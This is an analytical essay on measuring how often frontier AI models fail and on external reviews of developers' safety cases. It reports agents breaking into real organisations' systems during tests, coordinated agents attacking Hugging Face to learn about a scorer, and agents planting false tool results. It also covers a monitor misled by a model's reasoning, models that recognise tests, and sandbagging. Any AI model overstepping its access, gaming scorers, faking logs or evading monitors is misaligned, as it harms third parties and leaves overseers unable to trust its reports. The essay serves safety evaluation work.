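If a model recognises every test and always behaves well in them, its test record will be the same whether it never fails in real use or always does. More tests would not reveal the difference. Importance sampling would not either, because reweighting the test results only recovers the probability of failure in tests, which is zero.

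The calculation assumes that the unrecognised tests are a fair sample of real use, which is optimistic. A model might recognise every test that involves a cyberattack and miss only those that resemble ordinary chat. The 100 informative tests would then provide no evidence about cyberattacks. The calculation also assumes that the model never mistakes real use for a test, but if it did so 5% of the time, the result would change very little.

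The developer also has to know what share of the tests the model recognised. If the model mentions being tested in half of 10,000 tests, the developer might discard those and count the other 5,000 at full weight. But if the model also recognised 4,900 of those without saying so, the true share is 99%, and the record should count as only 100 tests.

### Suspicion and behaviour

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) cites several studies in which language models recognised tests, including *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025). Recognition matters for the bound only if it changes behaviour, and *SayDo* provides some evidence on whether it does.

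SayDo is a set of eleven laboratory and household tasks for models that control robots. Each task combines a harmless-sounding request with a hidden danger. In one, a colleague asks the robot to mix a solution from two bottles, which turn out to hold bleach and hydrochloric acid. Alt ran the tasks in six settings, from a chat question about an imagined robot to step-by-step control of a simulated arm. A classifier searched the models' reasoning for signs that they suspected a test.

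For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, 24% of episodes with such signs ended in an unsafe action, compared with 39% of episodes without them. The other two open-weight models also acted unsafely less often in episodes with such signs. Taken at face value, DeepSeek's figures put k at about 0.6, so 10,000 clean tests would be worth about 6,000 even if the model recognised every one. That is a much smaller loss than in the example with k = 0.

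The comparison can't show that suspicion caused the safer behaviour, because Alt did not control which episodes made a model suspicious. Across the models with visible reasoning, signs of suspicion appeared in 19% of episodes that required a single answer and 6% of those with step-by-step control. Unsafe actions were also less common in the single-answer episodes. Given those rates of suspicion and SayDo's mix of settings, a hypothetical model that acted unsafely in 20% of single-answer episodes and 70% of step-by-step ones, regardless of suspicion, would be unsafe in 27% of its suspicious episodes and 38% of the rest. If DeepSeek's 24% and 39% pool all the settings, the difference in setting could account for most of the gap.

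Suspecting a test can also encourage a model to act unsafely, because it still has to guess what the tester wants. In one episode with the two bottles, DeepSeek reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that the right answer might be to refuse. It then decided that the test "probably wants the pour done", and poured.

To find out whether a model behaves differently because it believes it is being tested, researchers have to change that belief and hold the task fixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) does this with a model built to show a marker behaviour when it takes a situation for a test. Adding a sentence to the system prompt that announced an evaluation made the marker more common, while adding one that denied it brought the marker close to zero on every set of prompts. Telling the model that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps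 because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. Developers therefore can't assume that the word "deployment" will hide a test. But the link between belief and behaviour was built into this model, so the experiment does not show how strong that link is in ordinary models.

*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) altered the internal activations of the open model GPT-OSS-20b and measured how often it then showed awareness of a test. Pushing the model towards flattery raised awareness about as much as pushing it towards scheming. Remarks about being tested are therefore poor evidence of a hidden hostile aim, since a model inclined to flatter may make them too. The experiment did not measure whether the added awareness changed the model's later behaviour.

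### Seven runs that reached the internet

More direct evidence came from a series of accidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. The company found this in six of the 141,006 test runs it searched. In September, it added a seventh run that the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

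All seven runs were exercises in which the model had to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

| Model | Effect on real systems | How the model described its target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Broke into a company with nearly the same name as the fictional one and took user data | Real, but part of the exercise |
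| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Simulated |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system, then stopped | Simulated, until it recognised the company |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside machine and read one person's information | Part of the exercise |

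Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 24,000, but that rate is not an estimate of how often Claude would attack a stranger's computer in ordinary use, because the prompts asked for an attack and Anthropic had switched off the safeguards that accompany its released models. Four of the six runs also came from the same exercise and hit the same company, so they are closer to one independent event than to four.

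In July, Anthropic said the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, and described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. In September it withdrew much of this, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

The company had meanwhile rerun the incidents from selected points with edited evidence.

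| Model | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Internal research model | None | Stopped attacking within ten actions in 5.5% of reruns |
| | Its reasoning now stated that the target was real | Stopped in 100% |
| | Its reasoning now stated that the target was simulated | Stopped in 0% |
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs of a real system | Said more often that the target might be real (88%, up from about 11%), but acted outside the test about as often (about 45%) |
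| | A plain statement that the host was on the public internet | Never continued by the same route, but looked for a simulated one in 22% |
| Opus 4.7 | Record showing that the company was a real business | Acted on its site in 67%, compared with 69% before |
| | Notice on the site that access was not permitted | Acted on its site in 23%, mostly just reading |
| | Message from the operator prohibiting access | Acted on its site in 0% |

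These experiments are better evidence of cause than SayDo's comparison, because Anthropic chose the edits. The internal research model was much more likely to stop when its own reasoning was edited to say that the target was real, while a neutral sentence inserted at the same place raised the rate of stopping only to 14%. But few real situations would make a model so sure that a target is real. In the unedited reruns, the model had the company's name in its context and still carried on 94.5% of the time, so its decision to stop in the original run may have been luck.

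Opus 4.7 already believed that the company was real, so more evidence of that did not change its behaviour, but evidence about permission did. A single measure of "awareness" would not have shown this, because believing that a system is real and believing that it is off limits had separate effects.

Mythos 5 is the hardest case to interpret. Its stated belief about whether the systems were real seems to have depended partly on what it had decided to do. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the responses it had received from outside systems, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of the responses to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly said it saw such signs after only 1% of its actions. Anthropic also interrupted the run at many points to ask whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model had committed to publishing the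 package, it acknowledged that they might in about 88% of answers. By action 250, the figure had fallen to about 15%, even though the evidence that the internet was real had grown.

Momentum may be part of the explanation. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when a reminder of which systems were in scope came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when it had taken three turns since the reminder. A short test that begins with fresh instructions would therefore make the model look safer than it would be on a task that runs for a day.

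The model's account of its surroundings also misled one of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts after the event. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could see the model's reasoning, and about 50% when the reasoning was removed. Seeing the reasoning led the monitor to treat the harm as imaginary, although developers often regard visible reasoning as extra information for a monitor.

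### The attack on Hugging Face

The models in OpenAI's incident had more information about their situation. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must exploit a specified weakness in a program. METR, an outside evaluation group, investigated at OpenAI's invitation. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and gained access to private records and repositories.

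About 95% of the agents involved ran on one model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal research prototype not intended for release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

METR traced the attack to a combination of causes. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way, so many agents had impossible tasks and looked for ways to cheat. They soon found out how to produce the correct answers, but thought an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by cheating. Many hoped to find information about that scorer at Hugging Face. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the answers they already had would have passed.

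METR's classifier found an interest in the scorer in 97 of 100 agents sampled from those that joined during the busiest period. The agents did not think the attack was part of the exercise. METR checked between 10 and 30 transcripts on this point and found that agents often acknowledged they were doing something unintended. A few hesitated on ethical grounds, and one refused to take part, but such doubts very rarely limited what the agents did.

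The agents therefore recognised that they would be scored, which gave them a reason to misbehave. In the example with 10,000 tests, a model that recognises a test behaves well to look safe. The ExploitGym agents were instead trying to pass, and behaving well on an impossible task would have meant failing.

The agents also planted false tool results in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, aiming to fake a legitimate solution later. METR saw only small trials of this method and could not rule out subtler changes to the transcripts. A clean log is weaker evidence when the system under test can edit it, and correcting for the grader's usual error rate does not account for this.

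METR's own findings need a similar caveat. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, even though some of the attackers had run on that model. It made mistakes that they took some time to notice, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

Dividing 700 by the number of agents also does not give a meaningful failure rate, because the agents influenced each other. One agent found a way into Hugging Face and others spread the news. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined. Suppose that one agent in 1,000 would start such an attack alone, and that 90% would join one already under way. Tests of single agents would show a rate of 0.1%. But in a connected group of 1,000, there is a 63% chance that at least one agent would start an attack, and about 900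 would then take part.

Anthropic later built a simplified simulation of the attack, including a message board with notes from other agents. None of its eight released models attacked the simulated Hugging Face. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in scoring attacked it in 38% of runs. The error bar on that figure suggests about 50 runs. If each released model had as many, seeing no attacks puts an upper bound of about 6% on each model's attack rate. That bound applies only to the behaviour of one agent at a time.

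### Broken tasks

In several of these accounts, the model's task was impossible. The internal research model at Anthropic began to look elsewhere after its target shut down on schedule. The early Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable, then tried eight times to end the exercise with a command that did not work. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a cybersecurity test that was impossible because of a configuration error. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own test systems.

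An experiment suggests that the lack of a way out contributed. Anthropic reran the research model's incident with an added instruction that it could end a broken task without penalty. In every rerun, the model gave up within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

In one case at the same British institute, however, testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and it took a series of unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

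To estimate a failure rate in real use, the developer needs to know how often users set tasks that can't be done as instructed. Anthropic says it does not know how often the conditions that produced harmful actions arise in deployment. Users do ask agents to repair programs without giving them the necessary password, or to find files that no longer exist. A test suite in which every task has a solution leaves these cases out, so they count for nothing in the estimate.

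### Errors in both directions

Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed how badly Mythos 5 could behave. The company says it had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It has since built one with a simulated internet. In that exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively.

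In every harmful run, the model had described its surroundings as fake in some way, and this time it was right. The results may therefore overstate what the models would do to real people, which corresponds to a k above 1 in the formula. The program that ran the exercise also steered the models towards misbehaviour. The transcripts alone do not show that the belief caused the harm, since a model that has already decided to continue may call the target fake to justify doing so.

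A developer might be tempted to disregard harmful actions in tests that the model recognised as simulated, because nothing was at stake. That would be reasonable only if the model could reliably tell when something was. Let b be the chance that it wrongly takes a real situation for a simulation. Its failure probability in real use is then

(1 − b) · (failure probability when it believes the situation is real) + b · (failure probability when it believes the situation is simulated)

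Suppose an agent never causes serious harm when it believes its surroundings are real, but does so on a third of difficult tasks when it believes they are simulated. If it mistakes real surroundings for simulated ones on one task in 10,000, it will cause serious harm on about one difficult real task in 30,000. Tests in which the agent believed its surroundings were real would show no serious harm.

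Training may make this mistake more likely. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, and the company suspects that its models therefore tend to assume they are in one when they are unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model treated reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour as acceptable because the website or program was simulated. It was usually right about the simulation, so a grader that checked only whether that belief was true would not have flagged most of these episodes.

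A model's awareness that it is being tested can make the measured failure rate too low or too high, and the direction may differ between two types of failure in the same model. An agent might refuse to help with a weapon because it suspects a safety test, and attack a server because it thinks the server is simulated. A single correction for test awareness would be wrong for at least one of these failure rates.

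Developers can measure k for common failures by changing whether a model believes it is being tested and counting failures under each belief. For a failure with probability 10⁻⁷ per run, a test would need about 100 million runs to produce ten failures, even if awareness had no effect. If awareness suppresses the failure completely, tests the model recognises will never produce one, and the developer can't tell the model from a safe one.

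## Reviews of safety cases for frontier AI

A developer who can't measure how often a model fails catastrophically may still be able to argue that it rarely does. Safety cases for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, mainly use three kinds of argument. The developer can argue that the model could not cause catastrophic harm even if it tried (an inability argument), that safeguards such as monitors and human reviewers would stop it (a control argument), or that it is not inclined to try (an alignment argument).

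Each argument concerns one factor in a product:

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(able, given an attempt) × P(safeguards fail, given an attempt by a model that is able)

Attempts include blunders as well as deliberate attacks. A developer who uses an inability argument is trying to avoid having to estimate failure rates. If the model can't do the damage, the second factor is zero, and the developer needs to know neither the operational profile nor the model's motives. A control argument needs a failure rate for the safeguards. The developer can assume that the model attempts harm in every session, but then the safeguards alone must prevent catastrophe. An alignment argument needs a rate of attempts, unless the developer can show that the model has no harmful goals, and even then the model may blunder.

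Inability is also usually a matter of degree. A model that completes a dangerous task once in 500 tries would fail most tests of that ability, but it would succeed about 2,000 times in a million tries.

### DeepMind's inability case

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind made an unusually explicit inability argument in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025). They argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro, used inside the company, could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend.

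The first half of the argument is that, to cause severe harm, a scheming model would need stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, which includes the ability to know and use facts about itself and its surroundings. DeepMind reasoned that the model would need this much stealth because ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, and a model would face comparable oversight.

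The second half is that the model is too weak in at least one of these abilities. Five tests measured stealth. In one, the model had to break a rule and remove the traces, and in another it had to word forbidden content so that a monitor would miss it. Eleven tests measured situational awareness, mostly with tasks that the model could complete only by noticing and changing a setting in its own environment. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly overall. DeepMind's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), describes the risk of severe harm as low because of the models' limited situational awareness.

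A scheming model would need both abilities, so showing that it lacks either one is enough. Showing that it lacks both adds less protection than it seems to, because both findings come from the same kind of test, and a model that deliberately underperformed could make both wrong.

### What the reviewers found

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by six people from outside the company, who each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They used Assurance 2.0, a method in which reviewers accept a safety case only when no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. Each reviewer first read the case alone, to avoid groupthink. The team then modelled the system, worked out how it could cause severe harm, and looked for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt that a step of the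 argument holds. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's confirmation bias.

The reviewers first had to decide what the claim meant. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so they took it to mean losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. It was also unclear whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind alone or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The reviewers divided the system into eleven parts, including memory, tools, permissions and monitors, but DeepMind had tested only the language model. The other parts can make up for abilities the model lacks. For example, a prompt that describes the company's servers gives the model some situational awareness, and a series of small, innocent-looking steps may need little stealth.

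Their most concrete objection was to the premise that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. Two software disasters caused such harm without stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost Britain alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

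Both incidents were accidents, whereas DeepMind was writing about scheming, and Knight's loss falls below the reviewers' own threshold of $1 billion. But the CrowdStrike update alone refutes the premise about human employees, which DeepMind needed to show that a model would require exceptional stealth. DeepMind could make the weaker claim that such disasters are very rare, since companies install enormous numbers of updates without one, but the inability argument would then need a failure rate after all.

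Barrett and colleagues also found that the 16 tests provided less evidence than their number suggests. Nine of the eleven awareness tests required noticing that a configuration file had to change, so they counted the eleven as only about three distinct tests. Of the five stealth tests, two gave meaningful support for the claim and two were weak evidence against it. In one of the two that counted against it, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35–56% of the time.

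A model that fails a test by leaving a configuration file alone, for example, may not have noticed the file, or may have noticed it and chosen not to act. DeepMind had taken no measures against deliberate underperformance. The reviewers concluded that the results moderately support the claim that the model does badly on these tasks, but only weakly support the claim that it lacks the abilities in deployment.

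The reviewers' broadest conclusion was that behavioural tests of a black-box model, whose inner workings the tester does not examine, can't on their own justify a high-stakes deployment. They noted that no known method can use such tests alone to demonstrate the required failure probability, typically around 10⁻⁹. DeepMind had tried to avoid this problem by testing whether a model had an ability thought necessary for severe harm, instead of counting failures. That works only if severe harm does require the ability and the tests would reveal it, and the reviewers found both assumptions poorly supported.

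DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review and had a chance to comment on a draft, but the published review contains no reply. Its best defence is in the original paper, where it had already noted ten of the reviewers' 20 defeaters, including the speed of AI systems and the small number of people in the human comparison. It still expected the case to hold for the near future. The reviewers objected that DeepMind had neither estimated the remaining risk nor explained why that risk was acceptable.

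The reviewers judged the paper by the standard for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to make one or meant it as research. They praised DeepMind for publishing the argument and the tests, and wrote that the gaps reflect the state of the field.

### A customer's safety case

In August, two of the reviewers and four colleagues asked whether a customer could reuse DeepMind's argument. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical company that wants a Gemini 2.5 agent to write software for its robots, which work alongside people. The company's limit for losses is $10 million, a hundredth of the threshold the reviewers had assumed for DeepMind.

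DeepMind's argument did not transfer because it relied on DeepMind's own oversight of the model, and a customer buys the model without that oversight. The team concluded that DeepMind's case was really a control argument. They therefore limited the agent to product code and added monitoring of that code and ways to shut down affected robots. They still had no evidence that these controls would work, so they changed the decision from deploying the agent to investing in controls and evidence. Their main claim had a target of one in 10,000. They had neither derived this figure nor assessed their confidence in it, and they listed this as an open defeater.

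The August paper predicts that inability arguments will probably stop working for the most capable systems, citing the stealth and situational awareness of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. An alignment argument that held in every setting would serve customers just as well, but the team knew of none. Customers therefore have to build control arguments themselves, often without the test data that a developer could supply.

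### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's risk reports combine all three kinds of argument. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the first report, in which Anthropic called the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 very low but not negligible. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6. It argued that its training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals, that its tests had found none, and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests. It also argued that the model's limited ability to plan and to reason in secret would make ambitious harm very difficult under Anthropic's monitoring.

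In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the report's conclusion about Opus 4.6 but was uncertain whether the model could have hidden dangerous goals. METR expected the model to recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial, and it knew of misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed. On one set of long programming tasks, for example, Opus 4.6 had cheated in more than 10% of runs. METR also complained that Anthropic never indicated how much misbehaviour would count against its claim. Without such a threshold, almost any test result is compatible with the claim that the model has no dangerous goals.

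Anthropic had also tested whether Opus 4.6 could misbehave so rarely that the misbehavior would not appear in a test but would occur in a large deployment. The model did badly, but Anthropic thought it had not drawn out the model's full ability and placed no confidence in the result. The rule of three could fail for a model with this ability, because the model could behave differently after the trials.

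The main evidence about the limits of the model's abilities was a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic reported that none of them thought the model could become a substitute for an entry-level researcher within three months. At first, three had called this likely and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, and METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them.

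METR wrote that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This field exposure is useful evidence against sudden, visible disasters, but much weaker evidence about the slow forms of sabotage described in Anthropic's report, such as hidden flaws in code that a later model could exploit. It is also unavailable when a developer first decides whether to release a model.

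The pattern was clearer in May, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. This argument also relied on a staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own later tests and because nobody had publicly reported such automation since the release. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that neither the report nor the review applies to the newer Claude Mythos Preview.

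METR had better access than DeepMind's reviewers. For the March review, it saw the unredacted report and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions, but Anthropic could veto publication. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an external review of the company's August risk report but had not done so.

### Starting before the model exists

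A different criticism is that these safety cases come too late. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point out that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, while safety cases for frontier AI mostly explain why a finished model seems safe. They want developers to list hazards before training, try to remove or reduce each one, and record who accepts the risk that remains. Otherwise, they warn, a safety case can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made.

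As an example of risk reduction, they cite a training method that OpenAI and Apollo Research used to cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%. They suggest that a developer might accept the remainder as residual risk. But if scheming still occurs in nearly 1% of cases, the developer has to show that almost none of it could end in catastrophe. A development record can show whether anyone considered a hazard while there was still time to design it out, but it can't establish the rate of catastrophic failure, as Littlewood and Strigini argued about airborne software.

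OpenAI has moved some way towards this approach. In September 2026, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

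By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company contains models in sandboxes during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely during internal use, and adds protections against misuse at release. The safety cases rely mostly on control and alignment arguments, so they need evidence of how often safeguards fail and how often models misbehave.

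### One catastrophic action in 10 million sessions

Suppose a developer claims that a new coding agent will take fewer than one catastrophic action per 10 million sessions, where a catastrophic action is one that causes more than $1 billion in losses or more than 100 deaths. At a million sessions a day, this limit allows a catastrophe every ten days on average. Limiting catastrophes to one per century at that usage would require a rate below one in 36 billion sessions. The developer therefore has to derive the target from the expected use and the harm that society will accept. The team with the imaginary robot company had not done this.

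Even the weaker claim would take 30 million sessions without a catastrophe to show directly. The developer has the following invented evidence instead.

| Evidence | Assumption that links it to the claim | Observation that would defeat it | Weaker claim that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attempted catastrophic action in 300,000 replayed sessions with simulated tools | The agent, its tasks and its tools behave as they will in real use | The agent recognises the replays and behaves differently in real use | Attempts occur in fewer than one in 100,000 replays |
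| Safeguards block all of 300 staged attacks | Real attempts are no harder to stop | The agent finds a route that no staged attack used | Safeguards miss fewer than 1% of attacks like the staged ones |
| Importance sampling gives a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per session | The altered agent produces every important kind of failure | An ordinary session reveals a kind that it almost never produces | The kinds of failure that were sampled are rare in the simulator |
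| The agent fails tests of stealth | A catastrophe requires stealth, and the agent did its best | A careless update by the agent causes a huge outage | The agent did badly on those tests |
| The previous version ran for 20 million sessions without a catastrophe | The new version is no worse and has the same uses | The new version misuses a tool that the old one did not have | The previous version's failure rate was below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
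| Alignment tests find no harmful goals | The tests would reveal such goals | Users report serious misbehaviour that the tests missed | The agent showed no such goals in the tests |

All of these bounds also assume that the grader notices every failure or attempt.

The first two rows provide the best argument because the developer can multiply their bounds. If attempts occur in fewer than one session in 100,000 and safeguards miss fewer than one attempt in 100, catastrophic actions occur in fewer than one session in 10 million. Each bound has 95% confidence, so the developer can be at least 90% confident that both hold. Raising this joint confidence to 95% takes about 370,000 replays and 370 staged attacks, which is still 80 times fewer sessions than direct testing.

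The multiplication assumes that the safeguards work as well against real attempts as against staged ones. An agent that can hide its intentions during replays may also be good at evading monitors, just as inputs that defeat one version of a program tend to defeat another. The bound rises to one in a million if the safeguards miss a tenth of real attempts, and to one in 100,000 if they miss all of them.

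The formula of Ord and colleagues shows how little doubt the claim can tolerate. If there is a 1% chance that the safeguards would stop nothing, the overall bound is

0.99 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.01 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁷

which is already twice the claimed rate. A 10% chance makes it about eleven times the claimed rate. Even these figures assume that the agent did not recognise the replays as tests.

A developer who trusts the replays but not the safeguards can still claim fewer than one attempted catastrophic action per 100,000 sessions. That limit is far too weak for a general release, but it means a trial of 1,000 sessions would have at most a 1% chance of a catastrophic action. The developer could also remove the agent's access to live systems during the trial. It is easier to show that a confined agent can't reach a power grid than that the model lacks the skill to damage one, although OpenAI's supposedly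 isolated agents did reach Hugging Face.

### Deciding before the evidence is complete

Such arguments are worth writing down mainly because other people can then find the mistakes. The reviewers could use CrowdStrike as a counterexample only because DeepMind had published the premise it contradicts. METR removed two significant and six minor objections from its review after Anthropic revised its report. In the study of the robot company, searching for defeaters changed both the design and the decision.

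A weaker claim may also be enough, as it was for the protection software at Sizewell B. An AI developer can reduce an agent's permissions, add an independent safeguard or limit the number of users until the claim that the evidence supports is adequate.

Developers also have to decide whether to train, release or withhold a model before all the evidence is in, and waiting has drawbacks too. British safety law addresses this with the principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable. Feakins and colleagues explain that an operator may stop reducing a risk when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. They acknowledge that this rule is hard to apply to a model that might cause an existential catastrophe, because the severity appears infinite, so almost no effort would be disproportionate.

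The AI safety researcher Greenblatt argues that safety cases have bad effects on how developers think, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Anthropic's five changed survey answers and its miscounted missing answer give this objection some support, because they all made the reported risk look lower. An organisation that needs a convincing argument to release a product has a reason to question unwelcome evidence more closely than welcome evidence.

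Outside review can correct this, but it has been slow. DeepMind's case was meant to cover the model's immediate successors for four months, but the external review appeared eleven months after it. In November 2026, OpenAI began placing assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for a secure on-site workspace, discussions with employees, and rules for settling disputes and publishing findings. Assessors with this access could challenge an assumption while the company can still change the training run or postpone the release.
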